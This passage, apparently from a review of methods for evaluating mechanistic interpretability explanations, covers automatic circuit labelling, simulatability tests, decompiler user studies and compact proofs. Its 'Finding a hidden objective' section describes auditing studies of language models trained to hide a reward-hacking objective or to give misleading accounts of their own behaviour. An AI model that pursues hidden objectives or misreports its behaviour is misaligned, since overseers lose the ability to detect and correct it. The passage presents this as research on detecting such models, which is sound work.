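Both teams compared their systems with human work. Arora and colleagues took eight groups that researchers had picked by hand from a graph of how Llama 3.1 8B finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. An expert and a language model labelled each group, and a simulator scored the labels. Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs that people had already annotated, and had language models describe both the human and the automatic groups.

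| What a language model does with a label | People | Automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts which input tokens activate the group (*ADAG*) | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Predicts how the group affects the output (*ADAG*) | 0.648 | 0.812 |
| Finds the group's one feature among ten (Patel and colleagues) | 66.6% | 80.8–93.4% |
| Finds the group's five passages among ten (Patel and colleagues) | 81.8% | 81.7–84.2% |

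All four tests measure how accurately a language model can use the labels. None measures agreement with the human labels, so an automatic system could score well while grouping the features quite differently from how the human labels group them. Neither team tested whether the labels helped anyone understand the network.

The second and third rows overstate the advantage of the automatic systems. In the *ADAG* comparison, the language model made 20 attempts at each label, and one was selected using the simulator's score. That selection would raise the model's average score even if its typical label were no better than the expert's. In the third row, a model matches a group's label to descriptions of features. Patel and colleagues' system formed its groups from the same kind of description, whereas people may have grouped features by their role in the graph. In the fourth row, which uses actual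 passages, the automatic groups did only about as well as the human ones.

Changing a group's activations is a better test of its label. Arora and colleagues did this with two groups, and both effects fit the labels. When they set the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. When they set the group labelled "capital city first token" to zero, the model's top answer became "Texas".

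The labels were less reliable on a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Setting the group "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 per cent, as one would expect from its label, but incoherent answers also rose from 5 to 21 per cent. Setting "urgent medication reminders" to zero eliminated harmful answers, but Arora and colleagues think this group has more to do with following instructions in general. If so, someone who relied on the label would misunderstand why the intervention worked.

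Patel and colleagues checked their system against a mechanism that earlier researchers had described. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model should first identify the state or country and then its capital. The system found a group for the state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features, and in the third, the graph contained no relevant features. But on arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to show the known steps.

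The main attraction of such systems is their low cost, about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with roughly 585 features. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had a language model pick the ten most interesting, and found two worth reporting. In one of them, the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers, although it didn't mention water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". Rough labels are good enough for this kind of search because a person examines the graph before drawing any conclusion.

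### Models that solve the task themselves

Automated simulatability tests a whole explanation. A language model reads the explanation and then predicts the explained network's outputs on new inputs. If the explanation is useful, these predictions should improve.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on networks that classify text, for example by whether a film review is positive or which profession a biography describes. The simulators were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters. They received the class names and, in most versions of the test, 20 examples of the classifier's decisions. The explanations were either concepts extracted from the network's activations, scores for the importance of each word, or written reasons. The concept explanations are the closest to mechanistic explanations, though they don't set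 out a full sequence of steps.

The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would match it only 50 per cent of the time. Yet simulators that saw only the class names, with no examples or explanation, scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. To reach 70 per cent, a simulator has to reproduce at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, since

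$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

These simulators had no information about the classifier, so the mistakes they shared with it must have had other causes. Error agreement can therefore be well above zero even when a simulator is given no explanation.

Concept explanations generally raised the scores of three of the four simulators by only one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with explanations than without. Different versions of the prompt, with and without explanations, led to the same prediction 77 to 90 per cent of the time.

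On film reviews, the simulators matched the classifier only 45 to 53 per cent of the time. But even with no examples or explanation, every simulator matched the correct labels more than 90 per cent of the time. They were producing their own labels for the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's. Instructing a simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers even when they differed from its own didn't raise its score, and generally lowered it.

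Poor explanations could score as well as good ones. For a classifier that had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the other offered "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 71.2 per cent on this task.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have contained little useful information. They think it more likely that the simulators relied on their own knowledge, because the pattern was similar for all three types of explanation and three of the four simulators. Consistent with this, explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was harder for the simulators.

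An earlier study by Poché and other colleagues had tried to prevent this by hiding the class names. The simulator saw labels like "Class_0" instead of "surgeon" and had to work out what they meant from the examples and the explanation. To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues created an explanation that only gave each class's real name, such as "surgeon" for Class_0, and contained no information about how the classifier works. It still scored 2.2 percentage points higher than the best real concept method and 13.8 points higher than the version with no explanation. When the class names were visible, the same explanation made almost no difference.

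Stronger simulators, or ones that reason before answering, might make better use of explanations. But they would also be better at the original task, so they could more often solve it directly, without using the explanation. The method is most useful for comparing explanations on tasks that the simulator can't solve from general knowledge, as long as the comparison includes explanations that should fail.

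### Checks before trusting an automatic score

An evaluator should begin by running the same test without the explanation. To test a feature description, the evaluator should replace it with simple rules based on the position and number of marked tokens, and with the description of another feature. To test predictions of a network's outputs, the evaluator should give the simulator the same examples with and without the explanation. The difference between the two scores matters more than either score alone.

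The test should also include plenty of the network's errors. GPT-2 small makes so few on ordinary IOI prompts that a simulator could score almost perfectly by always giving the right answer. If the network got half the prompts wrong, that simulator would score 50 per cent. A simulator that followed the rule "output the name that isn't repeated" would score the same, so the rule would add nothing. An explanation that covered the effect of the object might do better. As with circuits, the evaluator should report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

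A leakage baseline is an explanation that reveals answers without explaining the network. For a classifier with hidden class names, it can be a list of the real names. For IOI, it could be a list of objects, such as "bone", that often lead GPT-2 small to choose the wrong name. If this list helps the simulator as much as an account of the heads does, the score is not evidence that the account describes the mechanism correctly.

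The evaluator should use several judges and several random samples of inputs, and report each result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good arrangement in which two language models each write descriptions and test the other's. The descriptions and the tests draw on separate articles, and some of the false examples are passages that activate a similar feature, so a vague description is easier to catch. Several judges reduce the influence of one model's quirks, but they don't remove a shortcut that all of them take, as the four simulators did on the film reviews.

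## Test whether people understand the explanation

An automatic readability score is in effect a prediction of how easily people will understand something. We can test that prediction by giving people the explanation and seeing what they can do with it. Researchers have done this more carefully for decompiled code than for neural networks, and their results are a reason not to rely on either readability scores or readers' own opinions.

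### Forty reverse engineers and four functions

In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested whether machine-generated names help people understand decompiled code. The names came from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool that predicts names and types for variables in Hex-Rays output. The 40 participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person, all with some reverse-engineering experience.

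Each participant read four functions from open-source programs. For each function, they were randomly shown either plain Hex-Rays output, with names like `a1`, or the same code with DIRTY's names and types. They then answered two questions with definite answers, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line.

The names made no significant difference to accuracy or speed, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. If a reader has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly from the plain code, the study's standard error suggests that adding the names could plausibly leave that chance anywhere between 37 and 59 per cent. The result for time is more informative. With the names, readers could plausibly be anywhere from 7 seconds faster to 59 seconds slower per question, so names of this quality are unlikely to save much time.

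The averages also hide differences between functions. For a function that joins two file paths, DIRTY's output made clear that one argument was a piece of text, and readers who saw this version answered more questions correctly. On one question about a function that looks up an item in an array, readers with DIRTY's names took over three and a half minutes longer to reach the right answer. DIRTY had named a variable `ret`, which suggests a return value, although the function never returned it. It had also chosen a type with the wrong layout, so a pattern that experienced reverse engineers recognise as reading from an array looked like a reference to the array's size.

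### Two swapped labels

The clearest harm involved the function `postorder`, which visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each one. Yang and colleagues gave participants the purposes of its three arguments and asked them to match each purpose to an argument.

| Actual purpose | In plain Hex-Rays output | With DIRTY's names and types |
|---|---|---|
| The tree | `a1`, a pointer | `t`, a tree |
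| The function to call on each node | `a2`, a function | `e`, a pointer to something unknown |
| Extra information to pass along | `a3`, an integer | `cmp`, a comparison function |

DIRTY correctly predicted that one argument was a tree and another was a function, but it put the function label on the wrong argument. Almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong.

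Participants could have caught the mistake by reading the body of the function, which was on the screen. It contains the call `(e)(cmp, t)`, which makes sense only if `e` is the function and `cmp` is an argument. Participants who answered correctly generally said they had looked at this line. One wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use." Those who answered incorrectly had mostly relied on the labels. One explained, "The main giveaway is the naming."

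The p-value for this question is 0.011, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing all eight questions. But the researchers had anticipated the confusion, and the participants' accounts of their reasoning fit it well. The example is especially relevant to neural networks, where a researcher could easily identify the right groups of heads but swap two of their labels.

Names chosen by people can mislead readers, just as machine-generated names can. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment in which Avidan and Feitelson showed programmers functions with either the original variable names or consecutive letters of the alphabet. Some of the original names were worse than the letters, although presumably nobody had chosen them to mislead.

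### Preference and performance

In Yang and colleagues' study, participants' opinions of DIRTY's output were a poor guide to their performance. They greatly preferred its names to Hex-Rays's, though the names hadn't measurably helped them. They had no clear preference between the two sets of types. On a function from the encryption library OpenSSL, participants with DIRTY's version were more often right and reached correct answers faster, yet many complained that its types had hindered them. Across all four functions, people who answered incorrectly tended to rate DIRTY's types more highly than people who answered correctly did.

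Many evaluations of decompilers measure only people's opinions. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), for example, 12 participants each compared four decompiled versions of ten functions and chose the one that best helped them understand the logic. They could also see the original source code, so they already had a good account of what each function did. This kind of study can show which output people prefer, but a similar survey would probably have favoured DIRTY's names.

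Yang and colleagues also tested the usual automatic scores for recovered names, which measure how similar the names are to those in the original source. Greater similarity generally went with slower answers and, when measured by the overlap between fragments of the names, with less accurate answers too. The exception was a measure that uses a language model to compare meanings, on which higher scores went with more accurate answers.

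Four functions are too few to show that better names make code harder to understand. Each measure has only four values to compare with people's results, and the functions differ in difficulty. If DIRTY happened to recover the best names for the hardest function, similarity would seem to slow people down. Three of the measures had exactly the same correlation with time, as one would expect if they ranked the four functions in the same order. The study shows that nobody should assume similarity scores measure comprehension, but it can't establish how the two are related.

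The study has other limits. Three quarters of the participants were students, every function had to fit on one screen, and DIRTY was the only naming tool. No group saw the programmers' original names, so the results don't show whether accurate names would have helped.

### How professionals use a tool they know is wrong

Experienced reverse engineers don't expect a decompiler to always be right. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 of them as they demonstrated how they had analysed a recent program. Several said they used decompilers because the output was readable, though they knew it could be inaccurate. One who spent most of his time in the Hex-Rays decompiler defended this by saying that it "is only wrong in specific ways". When he saw what looked like an infinite loop, he suspected the decompiler, because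 programmers rarely write such odd code.

Thirteen of the 16 engineers also ran the program to test a specific hypothesis, and some compared its output with that of a known implementation of the algorithm they thought it used. One engineer, who suspected that a piece of malware used the Blowfish cipher, ran both the malware and an open-source version of Blowfish on a file of zeros.

A study that forbids such checks measures what people learn from reading alone, and it may overstate the harm a wrong label would do in practice. But readers of network explanations have less to guide them when deciding what to check. People know roughly what sensible code looks like, but nobody has comparable experience with mechanisms in neural networks.

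### Malware tasks with more readable code

Readable code can clearly improve people's performance, as an earlier study of the DREAM++ decompiler found. DREAM++ is a later version of DREAM, the decompiler that avoids `goto` statements. It also simplifies expressions and names variables by fixed rules based on how the program uses them. *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware* (Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues, 2016) compared DREAM++ with DREAM and Hex-Rays on six functions from real malware, including the Stuxnet worm.

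One of the functions generates internet addresses by alternating consonants and vowels. Hex-Rays's output tested whether a position was odd or even with several lines of bit operations on memory addresses, while DREAM++'s used `i % 2 == 0`.

Yakdan's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation* (2018), gives the full results. The participants were nine professional analysts and 21 students who had taken a course on malware. Each used every decompiler for two tasks without knowing which one they were using. They answered questions about what the code did, and a score above 70 per cent counted as a pass.

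| Decompiler | Students' average score | Tasks students passed | Professionals' average score | Tasks professionals passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM++ | 70% | 30 of 42 | 85% | 15 of 18 |
| DREAM | 51% | 16 of 42 | 79% | 15 of 18 |
| Hex-Rays | 38% | 11 of 42 | 61% | 9 of 18 |

Students did much better with DREAM++ than with either Hex-Rays or DREAM, and the differences were statistically significant. Professionals also did better with DREAM++ than with Hex-Rays, but with only nine people the difference wasn't significant. They passed as many tasks with DREAM as with DREAM++, but rated DREAM++ clearly higher.

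The graders could not be blind to the decompiler because the answers mentioned variable names. The researchers had also built two of the three tools. Biased grading is still unlikely to explain a gap as large as 30 passes to 11. A more plausible reason why Yakdan found a benefit and Yang and colleagues didn't is that DREAM++ changes far more than names. It also simplifies the code, and it names a variable only when the program's use of it gives a reason to. But because the study tested all these changes together, it can't show which of them helped.

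### Names people work out for themselves

In a newer study, *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to find the security flaws in two programs and explain how to exploit them. Each person had a language model's help with one program, chosen at random. Two graders scored every explanation out of 8, and the researchers calculated a rate of understanding by dividing the score by the time taken.

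Novices earned significantly more points per minute with the language model, coming close to the experts' rate, while experts gained little. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain. The paper reports a 98 per cent improvement, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, but elsewhere gives the novices' unassisted rate as 0.06. The measure also has a weakness. Participants could stop whenever they liked, so someone who quickly earned two points and gave up could have a higher rate than someone who slowly worked out the whole program.

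People who added more names, types and comments by hand tended to understand more, but the number that the language model added did not correlate with understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a hypothesis about the code, so a tool that supplies the name may remove a useful step. This is plausible, but understanding could also lead people to add more names, since a function is easier to name once they understand it.

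Misunderstandings were equally common with and without the language model, appearing in ten write-ups each. But three participants reported a nonexistent security flaw that the language model had suggested, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. A single convincing mistake can waste a lot of someone's time even if it hardly affects the average.

### Human tests of network features

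Most human experiments on neural networks concern single features or neurons. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues ran a large one on networks that recognise images. Participants saw some images that strongly activated a neuron and others that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The neurons of newer, larger networks were no easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Because the task has a right answer and guessing scores 50 per cent, it measures comprehension and not just opinion. However, it tests only whether people know when a neuron responds, not how the network uses that response.

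Recent studies have used similar methods on a smaller scale. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at images that strongly activated two features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water. They wrote what they thought each feature responded to, then predicted its activations. This took 25 minutes on average, even with only two features. The researchers discarded responses from people who gave missing or very vague descriptions of both features. That removes careless participants, but it may also remove people who tried and couldn't work out what the features were, which would make the features seem easier to understand than they are.

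*FaCT* (2025) covered many more features, with 38 people judging a selection of 260. For 200 of these, the researchers also made a control version without the highlighting that showed which parts of each image mattered. Nobody saw both versions of a feature, so participants could not apply what they learned from one to the other. The control is good, but the instructions focused on which features participants would consider interpretable, and a person can find a feature interpretable while being wrong about it.

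Controlled studies of people reading whole circuits or attribution graphs seem to be very rare, if any exist, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether the circuit diagrams in research papers help anyone who didn't draw them. Little work tests explanations even without human readers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but few test whether it explains them correctly.

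### Finding a hidden objective

A more practical test is to give people a network with something hidden in it and see whether they can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced such "auditing games" in 2025. As *Activation Oracles* (2025) explains, the organisers train a model to have some knowledge or behaviour that it doesn't reveal when asked. The organisers know what they hid, so they can check the investigators' answer.

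In the original game, four teams investigated a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

The teams' success shows that people with enough access can uncover a hidden objective, but it gives little evidence of how much mechanistic explanations contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained strong clues. Isolating the value of an explanation would require many more than four teams, some of them with all the same access except the explanation.

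Later versions of the game mostly use AI agents as investigators, which makes such comparisons practical. *AuditBench* (2026) covers 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The best tools overall prompted the model rather than examining its internals. Some tools found relevant evidence that the agents failed to use, and the raw output of tools that looked inside the model was too long and noisy to be useful without filtering. Human readers could also fail to use relevant evidence, so a study should record whether they noticed the relevant part of an explanation as well as whether they reached the right answer.

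*Pando* (2026) adds a useful control. It uses models that give a true explanation of their behaviour, a misleading one or none, and compares every method that looks inside them with a method that uses only the same set of questions and answers. When the models' own explanations were true, prompting did at least as well as any of the internal methods. A tool may therefore seem to reveal something that investigators could have learned by asking the model.

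Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy or hard to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how the organisers trained the model, and that it isn't clear whether a tool's success carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### How to test a circuit explanation on people

The decompiler studies suggest how to test whether people understand an explanation of a circuit. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small is a good illustration, but a real study should use a less famous circuit because some participants would remember the published answers.

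The questions need right answers that come from experiments on the network. If the answers come from the explanation itself, a reader can score perfectly by repeating a false statement. For the indirect-object circuit, an evaluator could ask:

- Which name will the network prefer on this new prompt?
- If we ablate all the name mover heads, will the network's preference for the right name mostly disappear, fall by half or barely change?
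- Which group of heads should we change to stop the network steering away from "John"?

Half of the prompts for the first question should be ones the network gets wrong, since any English speaker can work out the correct name without the explanation. For the second question, the correct answer is that the preference barely changes, because the backup heads take over. A reader who has learned only the simple three-step rule will probably get this wrong.

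Barez and colleagues suggest asking people to propose a fix for one of the network's errors, then testing whether the fix works. An evaluator could also plant mistakes in the explanation and ask readers to find them by experimenting on the network. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment that used planted changes to measure how well 35 people understood a piece of code. Participants took about two and a half minutes on code they had produced with a language model and over four minutes on unfamiliar code. Memory explained part of the difference, so participants in a test of explanations should all be equally new to the material.

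Participants should fall at random into four groups:

| Group | What participants receive |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Examples of the network's inputs and outputs |
| Neutral labels | The same examples, and a diagram of the circuit with names like "group A" |
| Proposed labels | The same examples and diagram, with the researchers' labels |
| Wrong labels | The same examples and diagram, with two of the labels swapped |

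Everyone should have the same time limit and tools, including a way to run the network. The neutral labels separate how much the names help from how much the diagram helps, as `a1` and `a2` did in the plain Hex-Rays code.

To create wrong labels, the evaluator could swap "name mover" with "S-inhibition". The diagram must contain evidence that would expose the swap, like the call in the `postorder` function. It could show where each head attends, since name movers attend to "Mary" and S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Without such evidence, reading carefully wouldn't help participants spot the swap. The evaluator should tell participants at the start that some labels may be wrong, and tell them afterwards which ones were.

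If the study covers several circuits, each participant can be in a different group for each circuit, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. This prevents a few very able people from distorting one group's result. Graders should not know which group an answer came from, which is easy to arrange with multiple-choice questions.

The study also needs roughly 170 independent answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent. For four groups, that means 680 answers, or 85 people answering eight questions each. Yang and colleagues had 273 usable answers for two groups, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

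### What the results would mean

The evaluator should record accuracy, time, confidence and preference separately. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the gain in accuracy it produces:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

Comparing the other groups shows where a gain comes from.

| Pattern of accuracy | Most likely meaning |
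|---|---|
| The proposed labels beat neutral ones, and wrong labels do worse than neutral ones | The labels are informative, and readers rely on them |
| The proposed and neutral labels do equally well, and both beat no explanation | The diagram helps, but the labels add little |
| The proposed labels do no better than neutral ones, and wrong labels do worse | Readers trust the labels without gaining from them |
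| The proposed and wrong labels do equally well, and both beat neutral ones | The questions don't test whether the labels are true |
| All four groups do equally well | The explanation doesn't help, the questions are too easy or too hard, or the study is too small |

The third pattern is the most worrying because the labels create a risk without a benefit. Yang and colleagues' results somewhat resemble it. DIRTY's labels produced no measurable gain overall, and there was a clear loss when two of them were swapped.

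Time matters mainly when accuracy is equal. An explanation that lets people reach the same answers in half the time is useful, but one that makes them faster and less accurate may just discourage them from checking. If readers given wrong labels take longer but answer correctly, they have probably noticed the conflict and resolved it.

The evaluator can measure confidence by asking people how likely each of their answers is to be right. If they average 80 per cent confidence but only 55 per cent of their answers are correct, they are overconfident by 25 percentage points. An explanation that increases confidence without increasing accuracy is harmful if people act on it, for example by deciding that a model is safe to use.

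Preference is still worth recording, since people may not use an explanation they dislike. But if they prefer a version that doesn't improve their accuracy or speed, the evaluator should report only that they prefer it. The evaluator also needs to report results for novices and experts separately, because an average could hide a large benefit to one group, like the novices' gain from a language model in Basque and colleagues' study.

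## When fidelity and readability conflict, and how to report both

Making an explanation easier to read often makes it less accurate. Some of this loss is unavoidable in a shorter explanation, but some comes from a poor method, and a better method would remove it. Before reporting fidelity and readability together, an evaluator has to work out which kind of loss is involved.

### Four causes of conflict

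Short explanations tend to leave out rare cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The short explanation is that each network's single attention head attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. But in a typical network the copying works reliably only for numbers above about 6, so the network may give the wrong answer when all four numbers are smaller. Such inputs are only about 0.01 per cent of the total, so omitting them from the explanation barely affects the average score, but the omission matters to someone who wants to know when the network fails.

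Familiar words can also misdescribe an unfamiliar computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines how a small model trained on Python code decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. It would be natural to say that the model "counts" how deeply the lists are nested, but someone who had read only that would not have expected the error. Here "averages" is as short as "counts" and more accurate, but often no ordinary word fits.

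Some behaviours depend on many small contributions that no short account can list. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections. The agent chose from the 3,000 connections that an automatic method ranked highest for each task. Khadka had to leave out induction because the list would have needed about 16,000 of the model's 32,000 connections to contain a faithful circuit. The ranking method is known to be unreliable, so a smaller circuit may exist. Still, the two-head explanation of induction clearly leaves out much of what GPT-2 does when it copies.

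Finally, a label can be broader than the tests behind it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI named the parts of their circuits after what they do on a particular task, such as "quote detector" for a neuron that helps to close strings. When they looked at ordinary code from the training data, some parts responded only to what their names described and others did not. This conflict is the easiest to resolve, because a label like "detects quotes in string-closing prompts" is only a few words longer and doesn't go beyond the evidence.

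### Losses that a better method avoids

Fidelity and readability conflict only if no available explanation improves one without worsening the other, and sometimes one does. Many methods find a circuit by removing one component at a time until removing any one more would change the output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how this can stop too early. Suppose a circuit has three components holding $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and its output is the exclusive or of all three. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. Removing one copy of $x_1$ changes the output, because the other copy no longer cancels, and removing $x_2$ changes it too. The method therefore keeps all three components, although $x_2$ alone would be easier to read and give exactly the same output.

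Another example comes from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use one set of features for several layers at once. A reader can consider features separately only if each neuron gets most of its input from one of them. In the ordinary crosscoders tested in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the largest feature supplied 30 per cent of a neuron's input on average. A penalty on the other features raised this to 60 per cent with essentially no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the network's activations. At 92 per cent, the reconstruction error was 25 per cent higher. Comparing only the 30 and 92 per cent crosscoders would wrongly suggest that the whole gain in readability required a loss of accuracy.

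### Choosing on the frontier

Suppose we plot every known explanation of a behaviour, with fidelity on one axis and readability on the other. We can discard any explanation if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The remaining explanations form the fidelity-readability frontier. Each of Huang and colleagues' plots of match accuracy against program length traces such a frontier for one network. A frontier contains only the explanations people have found, and a new method may move it, so it can't show that fidelity requires unreadable explanations.

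The simplest way to choose a point on the frontier is to take a weighted average of fidelity $F$ and readability $R$:

$$S = wF + (1-w)R$$

The weight $w$ converts between fidelity and readability even though they have no common unit. It also means that a wrong explanation can score well because it is very short.

A fidelity threshold prevents this. The evaluator rejects every explanation below a minimum fidelity and chooses the most readable of the rest. Khadka built a slightly softer version into the training of the circuit-finding agent. The agent's reward at each step is the change in

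$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of connections left out of $K$, $f$ is the faithfulness score and $\tau$ is the target. Above the target, only size matters. Below it, the penalty $\lambda$ is so large that cutting more connections hardly ever pays. With $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 20$, for instance, removing a tenth of the connections gains 0.1, but falling 0.01 below the target costs 0.2.

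The other option is to compare readability at matched fidelity. Most methods can produce a short, rough explanation or a long, accurate one, so the evaluator adjusts each method until its explanation reaches the same fidelity. Khadka compared circuit sizes at a faithfulness of at least 0.9. On a task about comparing years, the existing methods ACDC and EAP-IG needed 84 and 100 connections, and the trained agent needed 464. Khadka acknowledges that the agent did worse than ACDC on nine of the ten tasks. But the scores were only loosely matched. On indirect object identification, ACDC's circuit had 211 connections and scored 0.90, while the agent's had 1,123 and scored 0.96, so some of the extra connections may account for the higher score. A strict comparison would have required pruning the agent's circuit down to 0.90 as well.

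### One scorecard, three winners

The choice of rule can determine the result. The following invented numbers describe three explanations of the same network, all tested on held-out prompts.

| Invented scores | Short rule | Labelled circuit | Long program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Error agreement | 22% | 63% | 88% |
| Behavioural fidelity (average of the two rows above) | 60 | 80 | 92 |
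| Mechanistic fidelity (swaps with the predicted effect) | 55% | 85% | 80% |
| Parts that run without an explanation | None | All MLPs | Two matrices |
| Length in lines | 5 | 30 | 55 |
| Readability (100 minus the number of lines) | 95 | 70 | 45 |
| Comprehension (readers' correct answers; 50% with no explanation) | 58% | 72% | 61% |
| Lines needed to reach a behavioural fidelity of 90 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

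Averaging behavioural fidelity and readability with equal weight gives 77.5 for the short rule, 75 for the circuit and 68.5 for the program, so the short rule ranks first. With a threshold of 75 for behavioural fidelity, the short rule is excluded and the circuit ranks first because it is more readable than the program. At a matched fidelity of 90, the program ranks first because it is only 50 lines long, while the short rule grows to 70 lines because someone has to add its exceptions one by one.

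The weighted average also gives different rankings depending on the weights. If fidelity gets 60 per cent of the weight instead of 50, the circuit has the highest score, at 76. At 70 per cent, the program comes first with 77.9. An author who chose the weight after seeing the scores could make any of the three come first.

The threshold is the best of these rules for choosing one explanation to use, provided that the evaluator sets it beforehand and has a reason for it. Matched fidelity is better for comparing the methods that produce explanations. With a threshold of 75, a score of 74 fails and 76 passes, so the uncertainty in the scores matters. If error agreement is measured on 200 of the network's mistakes, the circuit's 63 per cent is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Its average is then uncertain by 3 or 4 points, which still leaves it above 75.

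None of the three calculations used the comprehension scores, although those scores come closest to measuring what readability is supposed to achieve. In this example, people learned most from the circuit, not the short rule. An evaluator who has tested readers should use their scores instead of the line count when choosing an explanation. Either way, the published results should include the whole scorecard, because other people will want the explanation for other purposes.

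### Explanations as proofs

The behavioural scores above are all measured on samples of inputs, whereas a compact proof uses an explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all inputs. If the explanation leaves out part of the network, the proof uses the worst case for that part. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, but with replacement values that would lower accuracy the most instead of zeros or averages.

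Gross and colleagues' networks for finding the largest of four numbers have 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A proof that uses the structure of the network can be much shorter than running them all. They show that such a network must get an input right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right, each containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 5, 40, 12, 7, the simpler inputs contain only 40, 7 and either 5 or 12. The shortest proofs also use the explanation of the attention head. Since the head attends much more to larger numbers, whatever the last number is, these proofs can group all the sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group.

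| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (runs every input) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The structure of the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The structure and the explanation of the head | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

These are averages over 151 networks. The first three rows show the trade-off, in which shorter proofs give looser guarantees. The last row shows an avoidable loss, because it uses the same explanation and a proof of about the same length but gets half the guarantee.

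A small example shows how that half is lost. Suppose the network's preference for the right answer is the sum of two parts, and both depend on a number $y$. When $y = 1$, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. When $y = 2$, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. The sum is never below 9. The crude method adds the lowest value of each part, 0 and −1, and guarantees only −1, because it combines the first part's value at $y = 2$ with the second part's value at $y = 1$. The better method moves the second part's average (0 when $y = 1$, 10 when $y = 2$) into the first part, which becomes 10 in both cases. The rest of the second part is never below −1, so the guarantee is 10 − 1 = 9.

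These proofs are a poor way to measure accuracy. If a network got 1,000 random inputs right, we could be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent, which is far better than a guarantee of 70.2 per cent. The proof adds certainty about untested inputs. It also tests the explanation in a way that is hard to cheat. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it wrong, and nobody can raise the guaranteed accuracy by choosing convenient replacement signals.

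Earlier researchers had published two different explanations of networks that take two ways of rearranging five objects and compute the result of doing one after the other. To settle the disagreement, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, and wrote a program that builds an idealised network following it exactly. The program calculates how far the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit in the idealised network, and then how much that margin could differ in the real network. If the margin is 5 and the difference can't exceed 3, the real network must be right.

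With Wu and colleagues' explanation, the proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any of them. Interventions had not exposed this weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network where that explanation couldn't be right, the results still supported it.

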